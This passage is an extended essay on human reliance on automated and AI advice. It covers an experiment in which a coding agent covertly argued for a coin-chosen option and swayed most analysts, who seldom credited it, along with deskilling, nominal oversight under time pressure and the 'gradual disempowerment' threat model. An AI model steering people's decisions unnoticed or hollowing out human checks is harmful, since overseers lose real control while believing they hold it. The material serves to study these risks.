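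Bad advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports on five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released in July 2026. People answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Far fewer did so when they also saw an AI suggestion, which was always wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The fall in accuracy is partly due to the design, since the suggestions were never right. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have no reason to check their answers.

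Experience is a poor protection against deferring to a machine. The Transmitter recounts a study of 50 professional mammography readers, in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers are a small group. Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues, who published the analysis in 2013, also found that the other 44 detected slightly more of the easier cancers with the aid. It may therefore have helped the less skilled readers and distracted the most skilled. In another study that The Transmitter describes, researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. Both groups shifted their valuations towards those prices by similar amounts. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

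### The agent and the coin

All of these experiments used wrong advice, so the researchers could count the errors, but much expert work has no known correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, an AI agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial that casts doubt on this. In their summary, when researchers covertly assigned people's AI agents an option to favour, the people chose that option 86 percent of the time.

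Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, report the study in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 analysts experienced in causal inference (using data to find out what causes what) to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made four decisions about method, and then recommended what to do with the programme. Turner (2026) describes some of the choices in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For instance, analysts could measure the crop per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could compare the farms' results or how those results changed over time.

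Both options were defensible in every case, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option, and according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, it was told not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement ranged from 92 percent on how to measure productivity to 81 percent on which farms to include.

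The 86 percent should be compared with 50 percent, because a coin chose the agent's side. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it about half the time, even if she always preferred the crop per hectare. Analysts who follow the agent 86 percent of the time choose a given option about 86 percent of the time when the agent favours it and about 14 percent when it favours the alternative. The difference is 72 percentage points, as Herdagdelen and colleagues also report. So in at least 72 or so of every 100 decisions, the analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.

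Among analysts who had already taken a side before they heard the agent's argument, 60 percent switched when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent switched when it agreed. This fits the pattern in the benefits office, where disagreeing with the machine is harder than agreeing with it, though the agent may simply have persuaded the analysts.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation looks weaker. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54 percent of analysts recommended this, against 36 percent when it favoured something else. In the main statistical model the effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. There was also no good evidence that the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy their own estimates contradicted. That difference was 23 points, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

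These results are less reassuring than they look, because the analysts were comparing their estimates with a target for improved productivity, and the agent had already influenced how they made those estimates. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. As in air traffic control, the smaller choices had limited the larger one, so an analyst can make the final decision independently and still base it on numbers that the coin flips helped to produce.

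Afterwards, 77 percent of the analysts used the agent's arguments to explain at least one of their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who gave it most of the credit. An institution therefore cannot learn how much its experts defer by asking them. The experts may be sincere, since people often adopt an argument and forget who made it. The simulator pilots sincerely remembered signs of a fire that never happened.

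TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. This is a fair defence of each analyst, since it is not foolish to accept a good case when you have no firm view. But other analysts heard a good case for the opposite option, and most of them accepted it. The merits of the options therefore cannot explain who chose which. Each analyst's choice depended mainly on which case the agent presented, and the analysts did not know that a coin toss had decided this.

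Pistillo and colleagues worry that people will rubber-stamp AI agents' proposals, even seriously flawed ones, and cite the trial as evidence. The evidence is indirect, because the agents never argued for an indefensible option. For the same reason, the trial does not strictly show automation bias, which requires people to go against other available evidence. The researchers also made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure their influence, so the effect may be smaller in everyday work.

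Everyday work may be worse in one respect. The coin toss gave analysts different agents, whose preferences roughly cancelled out across the group, but a commercial model is likely to have much the same preferences for everyone. If a thousand analysts each follow it on a reasonable choice, their studies could all lean the same way, and readers would mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

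Mediafax also reports on 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one, and their median time was 90 minutes rather than 65. The analysts without an agent were less experienced on average and had not been assigned at random, so the comparison cannot show that the agent prevented errors, but it suggests why people use agents.

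### When people refuse good advice

People also reject machine judgements that they ought to follow. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to predict how well students would do in business school. A statistical model predicted better than the participants did. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model work chose to bet on its forecasts over their own, but only about a quarter of those who had watched it make forecasts, including mistaken ones, did so. Participants gave up on the model after smaller errors than those they tolerated in themselves.

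Experts can be especially reluctant to take a machine's advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they let doctors use GPT-4 on difficult written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may have asked it poor questions, but others evidently received good advice and didn't take it.

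These findings seem to contradict the flight simulator results, probably because the participants received different feedback. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after every forecast, so they could easily see the model's errors. The pilots and the farm analysts received no such correction, and most office work is more like their situation than like a forecasting contest. If this explanation is right, people trust a machine too much when its errors stay hidden and too little when they have watched it make errors. That loss of trust also counts against fascination as the main explanation for deference, because someone dazzled by a machine should forgive a mistake or two.

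People make worse decisions when they defer too little to a machine whose judgement is better than theirs. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses tended to come in tasks where the AI alone did better than the person alone, and in those tasks people would have done better by deferring more.

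### What a reviewer can stop

The protection a human reviewer gives depends on how many of the errors reach her and how many of those she recognises. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year with software that gets 2 percent of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. An official who reads every claim and recognises 80 percent of the errors stops 160 of them. If she reads a random tenth of the claims just as carefully, she meets about 20 errors and stops about 16. If a second program instead picks out the riskiest tenth for her, and that tenth contains 150 of the errors, she stops 120, provided she still recognises 80 percent.

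| What the official reads | Errors she meets | Errors she stops | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| A random tenth | 20 | 16 | 184 |
| The tenth the second program picks | 150 | 120 | 80 |
| Every claim | 200 | 160 | 40 |

If the official checks a random tenth of the claims, the office can truthfully say that a trained person reviews its decisions, but 184 of the 200 errors still reach claimants. Far fewer get through when the second program chooses which claims she checks, but she then depends on it to choose the right ones. She cannot catch an error that both programs miss, and they may well miss the same ones.

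The 80 percent is also a high estimate, since she may read less carefully after months of correct answers than she did on her first day. If seeing the software's answer makes her look less closely and she recognises only 40 percent of the errors, reading every claim stops 80 of them. Her manager would hardly notice the drop from how often she agrees with the software. An official who stops 160 errors and makes none of her own agrees with it 98.4 percent of the time, and one who signs everything unread agrees 100 percent.

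So far the official has made no mistakes of her own. Of the 10,000 claims, the software decides 9,800 correctly, and if she wrongly overturns 2 percent of these, she adds 196 errors and corrects 160. If all errors are equally serious, the office would then do better without her review. In general, let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that she wrongly overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. In this example, *f* must stay below about 1.6 percent. This condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves, so an official who rarely overrules very good software may be showing good sense.

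### Reliance with and without reasons

How often an official agrees with the software is a poor guide to whether she relies on it justifiably or has become subordinate to it. Her reliance is justified if she has evidence that the software does well on claims like the one in front of her, and if she would stop accepting its answers if the evidence showed that it had got worse. She need not collect the evidence herself. If the office regularly has someone assess a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answers, and tells her the results, she can reasonably sign a claim that she has barely read. An official who would sign whatever the software recommended is deferring to it, even if she reads every page.

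This test needs right answers to compare with, and Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes they exist. A benefit claim usually has one, because the claimant either meets the conditions or does not. But whether to measure a harvest by the hectare or by its cost is a judgement call, and no record of accuracy can show that a machine makes it well. An expert making such a choice has to know that there was an alternative and have a reason for rejecting it that would still hold after hearing the case for it. An analyst has deferred to the agent if they measured the crop per hectare because the agent made a good case for it, but would have measured it by cost if the agent had made a good case for that. This is so even though crop per hectare is a good measure.

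## How skills fade when a machine does the work

An official who signs whatever the software recommends may still know how to assess a claim, but she will probably keep that knowledge only as long as she uses it. A colleague who joins after the software arrives may never gain it. Both are cases of deskilling, in which people lose an ability or never acquire it because a machine does the work. The story of the master and the servant depends on deskilling but gives no reason to think it happens, whereas research on industrial control rooms did provide a reason.

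### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Bainbridge described designers who think operators are unreliable and automate as much of their job as they can. The operator keeps whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate, which tends to be the awkward part, such as dealing with a fault that nobody foresaw.

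The easy work that machines take over also kept operators in practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the controls for a year may have become a beginner again. He takes over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but he now has less. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant had been doing, but someone who responds to an alarm has to act without it.

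Between alarms, the operator's job is to watch the system, and people do this badly. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators log the readings helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

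Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the computer's calculations in time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the job, it is unclear why anyone should trust him to do that.

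The argument applies only where a person must be ready to step in but seldom has to. An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice, but one who sees a single alarm a year gets almost none. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. A plant that can shut itself down safely and cheaply should do so rather than rely on an operator. The argument also doesn't show that people are only a weakness in the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that specialists often treat variation in how people perform as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it.

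Operators of an automated plant can lose the skill of running it by hand, and their successors may never gain it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had previously run them manually. A refresher course may be enough for those people, but someone who has never run the plant must learn the skill from scratch, and Bainbridge doubted that people would retain what they learned in a classroom without practice.

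People can also lose the knowledge they need to judge the machine, even if they can still do the job without it. NASA slides on airline accidents list this loss separately from faded skills and give the example of Asiana flight 214, which hit a sea wall at San Francisco in 2013. Its pilots had unintentionally switched off the automatic control of their airspeed and did not notice in time. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) makes a similar distinction for doctors, who need not calculate every risk score by hand but must know enough to spot an implausible one.

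### Pilots without their autopilots

Airline pilots are a good group to test because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years watching computers do it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls, turned off.

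Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills mostly intact but perhaps in need of some practice. Flying towards the airport without either aid, the pilots went off course in one of 48 assignments. They did worse in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that manages the route and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which none of the 16 had practised recently. Fifteen could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. An experimenter also asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent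 when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. The amount their minds wandered with the automation on was associated with their performance on the mental tasks.

This agrees with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures had faded. Bainbridge had expected manual skills to fade too, but she seems to have been too pessimistic, at least about pilots. However, Casner and colleagues did not test their pilots before their years with automation, and had no comparison group who had flown without it. Lack of practice probably explains what these pilots could no longer do well, but the experiment did not separate it from other causes.

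Writers on automation cite the Air France flight 447 accident more often than any other. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit, with two copilots at the controls. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling (losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle).

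In Flying magazine's account of the report, the crew were "completely surprised". According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The captain returned a minute and a half after the trouble began. None of the three pilots recognised the stall, so none of them took the action needed to end it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed, and all 228 people on board died.

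The sequence closely matches Bainbridge's account. The machine handed over control at the worst moment, to people who had not been flying the aircraft and had to work out what was wrong while controlling it. Most of the failures that the BEA lists are failures of understanding, which fits the simulator results. For example, the crew did not connect the temporary loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it.

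But BEA found that the copilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so the usual conclusion that automation had eroded the pilots' skills fits less well. Automation may still be the underlying cause of the missing training, since an airline has little reason to teach what the autopilot always does. The accident shows how such a handover can go wrong, but we can't infer from it how often that happens, because other crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise on similar Airbus aircraft and kept control.

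### Endoscopists without their AI

Much of the recent worry about doctors losing skills to AI goes back to one Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

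The rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill through AI.

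The patients before and after were different people, however, and had not been randomly assigned to the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for every other way the new patients might have differed. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which matters if the doctors were busier.

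In the later period, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, though this difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, one would expect the software to bring them back to at least their old rate. The data fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully at everyone, with the software making up about half of the loss.

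The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the 14 men's from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to drop back by themselves, and Budzyń and colleagues concede that this may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which is mildly reassuring, though the study is too small to settle whether doctors missed any dangerous growths.

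Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a polyp in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. In a letter printed under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors instead move their attention to other parts of the job, which they call "skill reallocation". They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. In its reply to this and other letters, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating.

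Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. In Norway, 13 endoscopists worked without it, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the software, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent afterwards. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the patients, that final rate was no real improvement on the starting rate.

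So the software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but using it did not measurably change anyone's skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between working with and without AI. That is plausible, but their null result is not very precise. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

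### Learning with an assistant

People who are still learning have more to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to work with or without an AI assistant while using a programming library that was new to them. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers most need to check what an assistant has written.

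Among the programmers who used the assistant, most of those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more. They chose how to use it, though, so the stronger learners may have asked more questions.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice marks by 48 percent, but they then did 17 percent worse in an exam without AI than pupils who had practised without a chatbot. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127 percent and prevented this harm, but its users did only about as well in the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot.

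The New Atlantis describes an everyday version of the same contrast. Early spell checkers underlined a mistake and left the writer to correct it, so each correction was a small spelling lesson. Autocorrect fixes the mistake before the writer sees it. The reviewers believe their own spelling has suffered, though they offer this only as an anecdote.

Writing experiments complicate these results, which suggest that people learn only from the steps they take themselves. In *Learning not Cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, then write one unaided. Those who had practised with the tool wrote better letters, although they had put in less effort. Just seeing a letter written by AI helped about as much. People can evidently learn from a good example, at least in a genre as formulaic as the cover letter.

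In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), 15 of 18 people who wrote an essay with ChatGPT could not correctly quote a sentence from it soon afterwards, compared with 2 of 18 who wrote without any tools. This shows that the ChatGPT users hardly took in their own essays, but not that they had become worse writers. The groups were also small.

AI can also teach well when it is built to teach. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active class with instructors. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* reports that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. All of these experiments measured learning over hours, days or weeks. Nobody has yet followed two randomly chosen groups of programmers, one using AI and one not, for five years to see which can still debug a program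 alone.

### When automation is worth the lost skill

Even if people become worse at taking over, automation may still make everyone safer, because they will have to take over less often. Let *m* be the rate of emergencies that require a person to take over, and *h* the chance that the person fails. The rate of accidents is then *m* × *h*. If automation divides *m* by *a* and multiplies *h* by *b*, the new rate is the old one times *b*/*a*, so risk falls whenever *a* is greater than *b*. For example, if automation makes these emergencies ten times rarer but makes people three times as likely to fail, accidents fall by 70 percent.

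In the flying experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *h*, the share of events missed, was 3 percent for students with only gauges and 41 percent for students whose computer aid had failed to report the event, so *b*, the ratio of the two, was nearly 14. The students with the aid had not had time to lose any skill and had only stopped watching the gauges, but the same calculation applies whatever makes recovery worse. If they handle every event the aid reports, the share they miss overall depends on how many events the aid fails to report.

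| | Events the student must catch alone | Chance of failing to | Events nobody handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges only | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Aid that misses 2% | 2% | 41% | 0.8% |
| Aid that misses 20% | 20% | 41% | 8.2% |

The better aid cuts unhandled events by almost three quarters, and the worse one nearly triples them. An aid breaks even if it misses about 7 percent of events. One that missed fewer than 3 percent would be an improvement even in the worst case, *h* = 1, where the students catch nothing themselves. This is why people don't worry that passengers cannot operate a lift by hand. Bainbridge reasoned similarly about faults that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. No operator could respond in time, so the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable enough, they should not build the plant.

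Automation has very probably made airliners safer overall, even if pilots' skills have faded. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate in *Airline safety* that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Better engines, weather radar and training account for much of this, and nobody can say exactly how much automation contributed. But the death counts already include any accidents that pilots could have prevented with more practice. Automation can also make flying more dangerous, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX, where an automatic system created the emergencies. IEEE Spectrum's *Fending Off The Tyranny of Tools* calls it the "automation paradox" when a system meant to improve safety increases the overall risk.

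Anyone using the formula to plan ahead should not treat *m* and *h* as independent. As engineers make failures rarer, operators get less practice, so *h* tends to rise as *m* falls. A company that measures recovery soon after installing a machine will be too optimistic, because its staff still remember the old method. It would need to measure again once most of them had retired.

An average accident rate also does not show whether failures happen together. Suppose each of a hundred hospitals loses its software on one day in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, about one hospital is down on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals use the same supplier and fail together, the average is the same, but on one day in a hundred no neighbour can help. Recovery is also worse, because the few people who remember how to work on paper cannot be in every hospital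 at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost systems on the same day.

The formula also leaves out what a skill is worth to the person who has it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch it to manual. Watching the plant was boring but carried a lot of responsibility, and it gave the operators no chance to acquire the abilities they needed. It also lowered their status, which deskilled workers sometimes tried to keep by insisting on high pay. The New Atlantis makes the same point about pilots, granting that automation has tended to make flying safer but arguing that its effect on them also matters.

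I doubt that many passengers would accept more crashes so that pilots could enjoy their work. A skill's value to its owner can reasonably decide the matter when little else is at stake, as in cooking, or when both methods are about equally safe. People have given up many skills without much regret. Yao mentions grinding grain and calculating with logarithm tables, and suggests asking whether an exercise was only a way to get a product or also how people learned to judge.

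That last kind of learning would matter even if machines never failed. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone has specified the goal. In the formula, *m* would then be zero, and losing skill would do no harm by that measure. Yet a benefits office with such software would still need people who could tell a claimant why a rule takes the form it does and recognise when a rule was bad. Officials have mostly learned to do this by assessing claims, including the easy ones that an office automates first.

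## How authority becomes nominal: speed, competition and the loss of alternatives

Officials can know the rules, read every claim and notice the mistakes, and still be unable to change a result. Their authority is then nominal, meaning they hold it on paper but cannot use it. Lost skill is one cause, but competent people can also be left with nominal authority because they have too little time, competitors punish any delay, or no other way of doing the work is left.

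Economists described something similar in ordinary offices long before AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, and a manager who lacks the facts often does best to approve whatever her subordinate proposes. Aghion and Tirole listed an overloaded manager and urgent decisions among the things that increase the subordinate's real authority. Pistillo and colleagues cite their work as a reason to doubt that a person who signs off on an AI agent's proposal has made the decision.

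### Supervision without time

In his conclusion, Lambert points out that a supervised machine acts first, and its supervisor may have too little time to counteract a harmful action. She can then only observe the damage. He warns that supervision in such cases "can be a lure", and the machine might as well have no supervisor. His classification, however, does not measure how long a supervisor has to intervene.

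A time budget can show whether this is so. Suppose a sensor detects an object 3 km away, closing at 300 metres per second. The object will arrive in ten seconds, but the operator has much less time than that to decide what to do. The durations below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Time it takes | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor confirms that the object is real | 2 s | 8 s |
| The system displays it to the operator | 1 s | 7 s |
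| The operator works out what it is | 4 s | 3 s |
| The operator gives a command and the machine carries it out | 2 s | 1 s |

The time left for deciding is the object's distance divided by its speed, minus the time the other steps take. Here it is one second. If the machine has to stop the object at least 600 metres away, the operator has two seconds less, so the other steps alone take one second more than is available. If three objects arrive together and she has to look at them one by one, just understanding them takes twelve seconds.

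An object moving at 30 metres per second would leave the operator 91 seconds to decide. Her screen, training and stop button are the same in both cases, but her authority is nominal when she has too little time to use it. An institution therefore has to time the steps to find out whether a person controls a machine, because its organisation chart cannot show this. The test should preferably use a tired operator who does not expect it. Allowing four seconds to understand an alarm may be optimistic, since the crew of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes and never recognised the stall.

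Doubling the detection range adds ten seconds to the time budget, whereas a screen that works twice as fast adds half a second. If no improvement is enough, people can still decide in advance what the machine should do, as railways did with interlocking, unless the machine innovates.

### The flash crash

Financial markets provide a well-documented civilian case. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, then quickly recovered most of the loss. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, below the previous day's close.

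The staff of two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 pm an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The firm had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon were trading them back and forth. This increased the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

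The exchange's software then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon rose. Five seconds was too short for anyone to assess the market, but the pause didn't require anyone to, because the exchange had decided beforehand what would trigger it.

In the market for individual shares, many firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Some firms then stopped trading. This was sensible for each of them, but it left so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The people at these firms had the power to refuse to trade, but they could not see what would happen if many of them used it at once.

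The crash is good evidence that people can lack the time to supervise a system effectively. Regulators with all the records needed almost five months to publish an explanation, and traders had only minutes. It is weaker evidence that the firm that started the sale lacked time, because the firm could have switched its program off but let it run until about 2:51. The crash also did not require an innovating machine, since the selling program was automatic in Lambert's sense and did exactly what the firm had told it to do. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The surprise came from how the programs affected one another. People also still had some alternatives, since the exchanges could undo the worst trades afterwards.

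More time does not help much if people cannot work out what is wrong. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began to flood the market with orders because it had installed new software incorrectly on one of its eight servers. According to the SEC, the staff needed about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The staff had the authority to intervene and used it, but they did not understand the fault well enough. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

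### What a human step costs

A firm that slowed down its trading programs would have more time to supervise them, but if it did so alone, it would lose trades to faster rivals. Automation also makes each remaining human step a larger share of the total time. Suppose a team spends 90 hours on a project and then a person spends 10 hours checking the result. Dropping the check would make the team 1.1 times as fast. If AI cuts the first part to nine hours, the check takes up more than half of the 19-hour total, and dropping it would make the team 2.1 times as fast. The same 10-hour check catches the same errors, but the team now gives up far more speed to keep it. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

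Pistillo and colleagues expect competitive pressure to remove people from AI research step by step. However, those who keep a slower human check lose to those who drop it only if speed matters more to the outcome than quality, and if the errors the check would have caught harm other people or come too late to affect who wins. Knight Capital lost money from its own error within an hour and merged with a rival the following year, so in that case carelessness was a competitive disadvantage.

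Competition also cannot remove a step that every competitor has to keep. Airlines compete on cost but still put two pilots in every large airliner because regulators require it. After the flash crash, American exchanges introduced common limits that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far. Because the limits were common, no exchange lost business by being the only one to pause trading. Common rules are harder to make when the competitors are countries, or when nobody can verify that a rival is keeping its checks.

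### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They asked whether people could lose their influence through a long series of replacements, each of which seemed reasonable to whoever made it. Writers on AI risk often imagine instead that an AI system seizes power.

The argument assumes that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People control these institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions would stop working without them.

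Kulveit and colleagues then suppose that AI will be able to do most of this work better or more cheaply, and that competition will push firms and governments to use it. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, so people's implicit control weakens. Their explicit control may weaken too, since a government that does not rely on its citizens' work or taxes can more easily ignore their votes. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others, because economic power brings political influence, and both affect culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over these institutions even if no AI system plans it.

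In Hegel's story of the master and the servant, the master is in trouble because he needs the servant. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes nearly the reverse problem, in which people are in trouble because nobody needs them any longer.

There is some evidence, but not much, that governments neglect people they do not need. Governments that live on oil revenue are the nearest test, because they can do without most of their citizens' taxes. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general sign that oil had made them less democratic. Pensioners also count against the claim, since most of them no longer work and many democracies treat them generously. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers on whom the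 state still depends, and that no state has yet been able to do without both groups.

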